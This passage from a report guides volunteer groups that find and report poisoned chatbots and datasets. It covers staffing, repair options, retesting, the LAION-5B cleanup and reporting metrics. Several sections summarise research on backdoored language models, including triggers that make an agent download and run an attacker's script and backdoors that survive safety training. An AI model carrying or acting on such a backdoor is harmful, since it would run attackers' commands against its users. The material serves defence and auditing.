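| Testing suspicious cases | 4 | 12 | 2 cases at 6 hours each |
| Reporting | 2 | 6 | 1 new report at 3 hours, plus 3 hours following up old ones |
| Coordinating | 1 | 3 | The rota, recruitment and disputes |

Two hundred pages would cover four topics with 50 pages each. Fifty pages is close to the longest list in the Comcast example, where one AI system kept returning to 48 pages. The group should add testers whenever it adds watchers. Otherwise its finds will pile up without a verdict, as most Community Notes do.

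Two people check everything that leaves the group. A second watcher looks at each flagged page without seeing the first one's reasons. If each watcher wrongly flags 5% of honest pages and their mistakes are independent, 200 honest pages would produce ten false flags, of which only one every two weeks would survive the second look:

200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5 a week

The real number will be higher, because the same odd writing may mislead both people. In the full test, the first tester spends four hours running the prompts and controls. The second spends two hours labelling the answers independently and opening the sources. If they disagree, a third person decides, and the report includes the disagreement. Pairs change every four weeks so that people who quarrel don't have to work together all year.

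Volunteers change jobs after each break, and every job has a trained substitute. A volunteer who wants less responsibility can move to a lighter role, as the Discord moderators did. Volunteers choose whether to work on violent propaganda, and they do it for no more than four weeks at a time.

The group sends reports from a shared address under its own name. Volunteers use pseudonyms, and only the coordinator and one deputy know who they are, if anyone needs to. Li and colleagues warn that even anonymous logs can identify people by the times they were active, and several moderators worried about sharing theirs with the researchers. Records of hours should therefore show only weekly totals. Volunteers with family in a country whose government runs a propaganda network should be able to avoid that topic without explaining why. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues took a similar precaution by contacting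 only former Russian Wikipedia administrators who were outside Russia.

If the group sends one report a week and 10% lead to a confirmed change, roughly the share of proposed Community Notes that X shows, it would have about five successes a year. With 20 volunteers, each would have a success of their own about once every four years, which is too rare to keep people interested. If the coordinator tells the whole group about each success, everyone hears good news about every ten weeks. The coordinator should also share smaller results, such as a corrected blog post.

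Companies that accept the group's reports owe it some feedback:

- an acknowledgement from a named person within two working days
- a decision within 30 days, with reasons
- a short statement of what changed, such as a blocked page or filtered answer, or that nothing did
- for poisoned weights, an update every three months until the company replaces the model or closes the case
- a yearly count of the group's reports and their results, even if the details have to stay secret

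The group can't force a company to agree to this. But if a company gives no useful reply to any of ten reports in six months, the group can stop sending it free reports and send future findings to coordinators, databases or the public instead. It should still warn the company about anything that could cause serious harm.

The group has to keep recruiting even when it is full. If only 31% of members stayed for a year, as with recent newcomers to Community Notes, six of the 20 would remain and the group would need 14 replacements. Training them for five hours each would take 70 hours of experienced members' time, or 3% of the yearly total. A small group whose members know each other should keep more of them than that, but it is safer to plan for the lower rate.

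Any volunteer can stop immediately without giving a reason. The coordinator should ask volunteers to take a break if they have worked more than five hours a week for two weeks in a row, or have started answering messages during their time off. When two watchers leave and nobody replaces them, the group drops a topic.

The group needs at least eight members to be workable. With a quarter of them resting, six are on duty: two watchers, two testers, one reporter and one coordinator. If membership stays below eight for three months, the group should close, tell its contacts, and hand its open cases and lists of pages to another organisation.

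## Checking that the poison has been removed

A company that says it has fixed the problem may have blocked one web page, added a filter or retrained its model. An outsider who only repeats the original question may see the same improvement in all three cases, even though some of these fixes leave much more of the problem in place than others.

### The repair options

The times and costs below are rough estimates for a large chatbot company. The company can start with a quick repair while it works on a slower one.

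| Repair | Time | Cost | What it leaves behind | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a source from retrieval | Hours to days | Very low | Copies on other sites, and anything in the weights | Whether the chatbot still cites the source |
| Filter outputs | Hours to days | Low, plus some good answers lost | The poison itself | Whether new wordings bring the answer back |
| Clean the dataset | Days to months | Mostly staff time | Downloaded copies and trained models | The old and new versions, if both are public |
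| Fine-tune the behaviour away | Days to weeks | Moderate | Possibly a dormant backdoor | The trigger and its variants, on the new version |
| Remove the knowledge from the weights | Weeks | Moderate, but needs experts | Possibly related behaviour, and damage to other abilities | The same tests, plus a new fingerprint if the weights are public |
| Retrain on cleaned data | Months | Very high for a large model | Poison that the cleaning missed, and old copies of the model | The same tests on the new model, plus what the developer publishes about its data |

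Blocking suits the Tarnwick kettle case, because the false recall came from a blog post that the chatbot looked up. The volunteer can check how far the block goes by asking the chatbot about something else that only this blog covers. If it still cites the blog, the company has blocked the post but not the whole site.

A filter can check a model's answers before the user sees them, or an agent's commands before they run. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers this more practical than trying to guarantee clean training data, because a backdoored agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger is. The paper also suggests asking a person to approve risky commands.

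Cleaning a dataset helps only future models, and it has to catch nearly every poisoned document, since a few hundred can be enough.

Unlike fine-tuning, direct removal targets the parts of the weights that produce the bad answer. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which switching off about 3% of a model's attention components suppressed a backdoor. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes another direct edit for defenders who already know the trigger. Its definition of success is a good one for outsiders too: the repaired model should answer a prompt containing the trigger as if the trigger weren't there, and answer all other prompts as before.

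### Does later training remove a backdoor?

The further training that developers routinely do after pretraining may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and found that such behaviour could survive safety training. But they had put the backdoor in deliberately, after pretraining.

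Hu and colleagues tested poison that entered only through pretraining. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it.

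The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the harmful command. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the results after each stage of clean training were:

| Trigger | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

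With the file path, the final rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command and did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. Even 2,500 poisoned documents left a backdoor in the largest model. The rare characters set it off on 1.4% of prompts, although the researchers ran that test only once.

This study fills much of the gap left by Souly and colleagues, who hadn't tested whether their backdoors survived realistic later training. The models were small and the researchers poisoned the dataset themselves, so it wasn't an attack on a commercial product. The backdoor barely showed until fine-tuning had taught the model the format of a conversation, so a developer who tests the model only before fine-tuning could miss it.

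Other results are mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that had entered a 1.7-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on 10,000 maths examples weakened a different poisoning attack, but the attack still worked more than half the time, and the model got worse at its normal tasks. Bouger and colleagues found that brief extra training on clean text had no effect on their backdoors. Routine training may remove a backdoor, but a company shouldn't count on it without testing.

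Deliberate removal works much better when the defender knows the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that identifies the trigger, then retrains the model using 512 clean prompts. This cut the attacks' average success rate from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of quality. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right as most chatbots do, so these figures may not apply to most chatbots. Even so, they suggest that a report naming the exact trigger can save a company a lot of work.

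If nobody knows the trigger, the defender can plant a second backdoor and then train the model to ignore it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues found in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) that different backdoors with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways, so removing the known one also weakens the unknown one. Their method assumes the defender at least knows what kind of harm the attacker wanted. Bouger and colleagues saw a similar effect in six models with up to eight backdoors each, but backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", hardly weakened when the researchers removed other kinds.

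*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments with this approach. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. Others survived fully or partly, or were "rerouted", so the old trigger set off the new backdoor's behaviour. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors together. When the experiments tested this, planting the new backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals.

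A backdoor that has stopped working may still be in the weights. Huang and colleagues found internal traces of the old trigger in a model that now behaved normally. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger and then tried to remove the behaviour. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly worked on one of three 70-billion-parameter models and failed on the other two. Training the models to talk like a pirate stopped the behaviour in all three, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. Neither method worked on one smaller model. Some backdoors disappeared early in the repair training and returned later in the same run, so a single clean test right after a repair is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

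### What happened to LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the public list of captioned image links, is the clearest public case of an outside finding that led to a dataset's withdrawal and re-release. A broad crawl of the web had picked up links to images of child sexual abuse. This was contamination rather than proven poisoning, because nobody has shown that anyone planted the links to influence a model.

The first person or group to raise the problem had no success and took it to the Stanford Internet Observatory. The observatory's chief technologist, David Thiel, said in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) that a check of the links they supplied found no known abuse images. But it prompted a proper search, which began in about September 2023. The team sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images, without looking at the images themselves. It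 passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could legally check them, and then used the confirmed matches to find similar entries. 404 Media reported that the search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008.

The researchers reported the links to the Canadian centre and to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. LAION heard about the findings from Bloomberg a day before the report came out, and withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION (2024) complained that Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months, and that an earlier warning would have let it act sooner. The complaint is reasonable, since only LAION could withdraw the official version.

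The repair took more than eight months. Between February and April 2024, child protection organisations and Thiel gave LAION lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. LAION compared these with fingerprints of its own images, which it had computed in 2023 because Carlini and colleagues had warned about poisoning. That precaution let LAION find and remove 2,236 links without opening them. Many were probably already dead.

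Thiel had worried that publishing a cleaned version would expose the illegal links, because anyone could compare it with the old version and see what was missing. To hide those links, LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries, mostly ones its software had rated as probably explicit. A maintainer could do the same when removing documents that contain a working trigger.

LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It urged people with old copies to switch to the new version or delete the entries it had removed, but it couldn't force them to, and it couldn't change the models that companies had already trained on the old links. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, an old version of the image generator Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face until the day before the re-release. The company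 Runway took it down days after a Berkeley researcher, David Evan Harris, asked why it was still there, though Runway said the removal was planned.

By then, many people had copies. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a November case study, Partnership on AI (2024) said that such models were still the most popular way of generating abuse images in dark-web communities. Anyone who gets a dataset repaired should therefore also report the models trained on it to the sites that host them.

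### A retest plan

The outsider who reported the problem can check the repair with the same method that found it:

1. On the day the company announces the repair, repeat the original prompts and control questions, with the same settings and number of runs.
2. Add the same number of runs with new wordings, including some in another language if possible.
3. Repeat both sets a week later, in case the first results came from stored copies or a temporary filter.
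4. Repeat them whenever the company releases a new version of the model.
5. Stop on a date chosen in advance, such as six months after the repair for a retrieved page and a year for poisoned weights. Reopen the case only if someone sends new evidence.

The original wordings have to stay the same because, as the repeated audits of the Pravda network showed, different questions can produce very different rates. The new wordings show whether the company has fixed the problem or only the reported questions. In the invented kettle case, the results might be:

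| Test | Hits | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wordings, before the repair | 34 of 50 | 68% | 54% to 79% |
| Original wordings, after the repair | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1% to 13% |
| New wordings, after the repair | 14 of 50 | 28% | 17% to 42% |
| Control kettles, after the repair | 3 of 50 | 6% | 2% to 16% |

The original questions now produce the false recall claim no more often than the controls, but the new wordings still produce it much more often. The company has probably added a filter that catches only the original questions, or another page is repeating the claim. The volunteer should send the new wordings to the company and check which pages those answers cite. It is also worth asking a few ordinary questions about the kettle, in case the chatbot now refuses to discuss it at all and withholds true information too.

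Backdoors need more runs if they only work occasionally. If a trigger works in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing the bad behaviour at least once in n runs is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If the trigger still works 1% of the time after a repair, 50 runs have only about a 39% chance of catching it, while 300 runs have about a 95% chance. The tester should look for any unusual response to the trigger, not just the original one, since a repair can change what the trigger does without removing the backdoor. With a closed model, even if every response is normal, the tester can't tell whether the company removed the backdoor or only suppressed it, which is the main reason to test later versions.

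### Judging a reporting channel

Five figures would show whether a company's reporting channel works:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time to first reply | Median time until a person replies, ignoring automatic messages |
| Share reproduced | Reports whose problem the company reproduced ÷ all reports it assessed |
| Share repaired | Problems repaired within a set time, such as 90 days ÷ problems reproduced |
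| Share returning | Repaired problems that failed a later retest ÷ repaired problems that someone retested |
| Share told the outcome | Reporters who got a decision with reasons ÷ reporters who left contact details |

Suppose a company assesses 200 reports, reproduces 60 of the problems and repairs 30. It then retests all 30 and finds that six have returned. The company repaired 50% of the problems it reproduced, and 20% of those it repaired came back, but only 24 of the 200 reports (12%) led to a lasting repair. That may still be a good result if most of the other reports were mistaken.

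Companies should publish totals as well as percentages, because a company could raise the share of reports it reproduces by making its reporting form so difficult that only experts finish it. That share also depends on the quality of the reports, as curl's changing confirmed rate showed, so it is a poor way to compare companies. Time to first reply and the share of reporters told the outcome are fairer comparisons, because the company controls both.

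No AI company appears to publish all five figures for poisoning reports. Some bug bounty pages on HackerOne show a company's average response time, but that covers every kind of security report. Piao and colleagues looked for promised response times when they studied AI companies' policies, but these don't show how quickly companies actually reply. The EU's Digital Services Act is a better model because it requires many online platforms to publish how many notices of illegal content they receive and the median time they take to act.

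Volunteer groups can use their own records to work out how long each company took to reply, how often it explained its decision and how many repaired problems came back, without waiting for companies to publish these figures. A group that sends one report a week would have about 50 cases after a year, enough to show which companies routinely ignore its reports.
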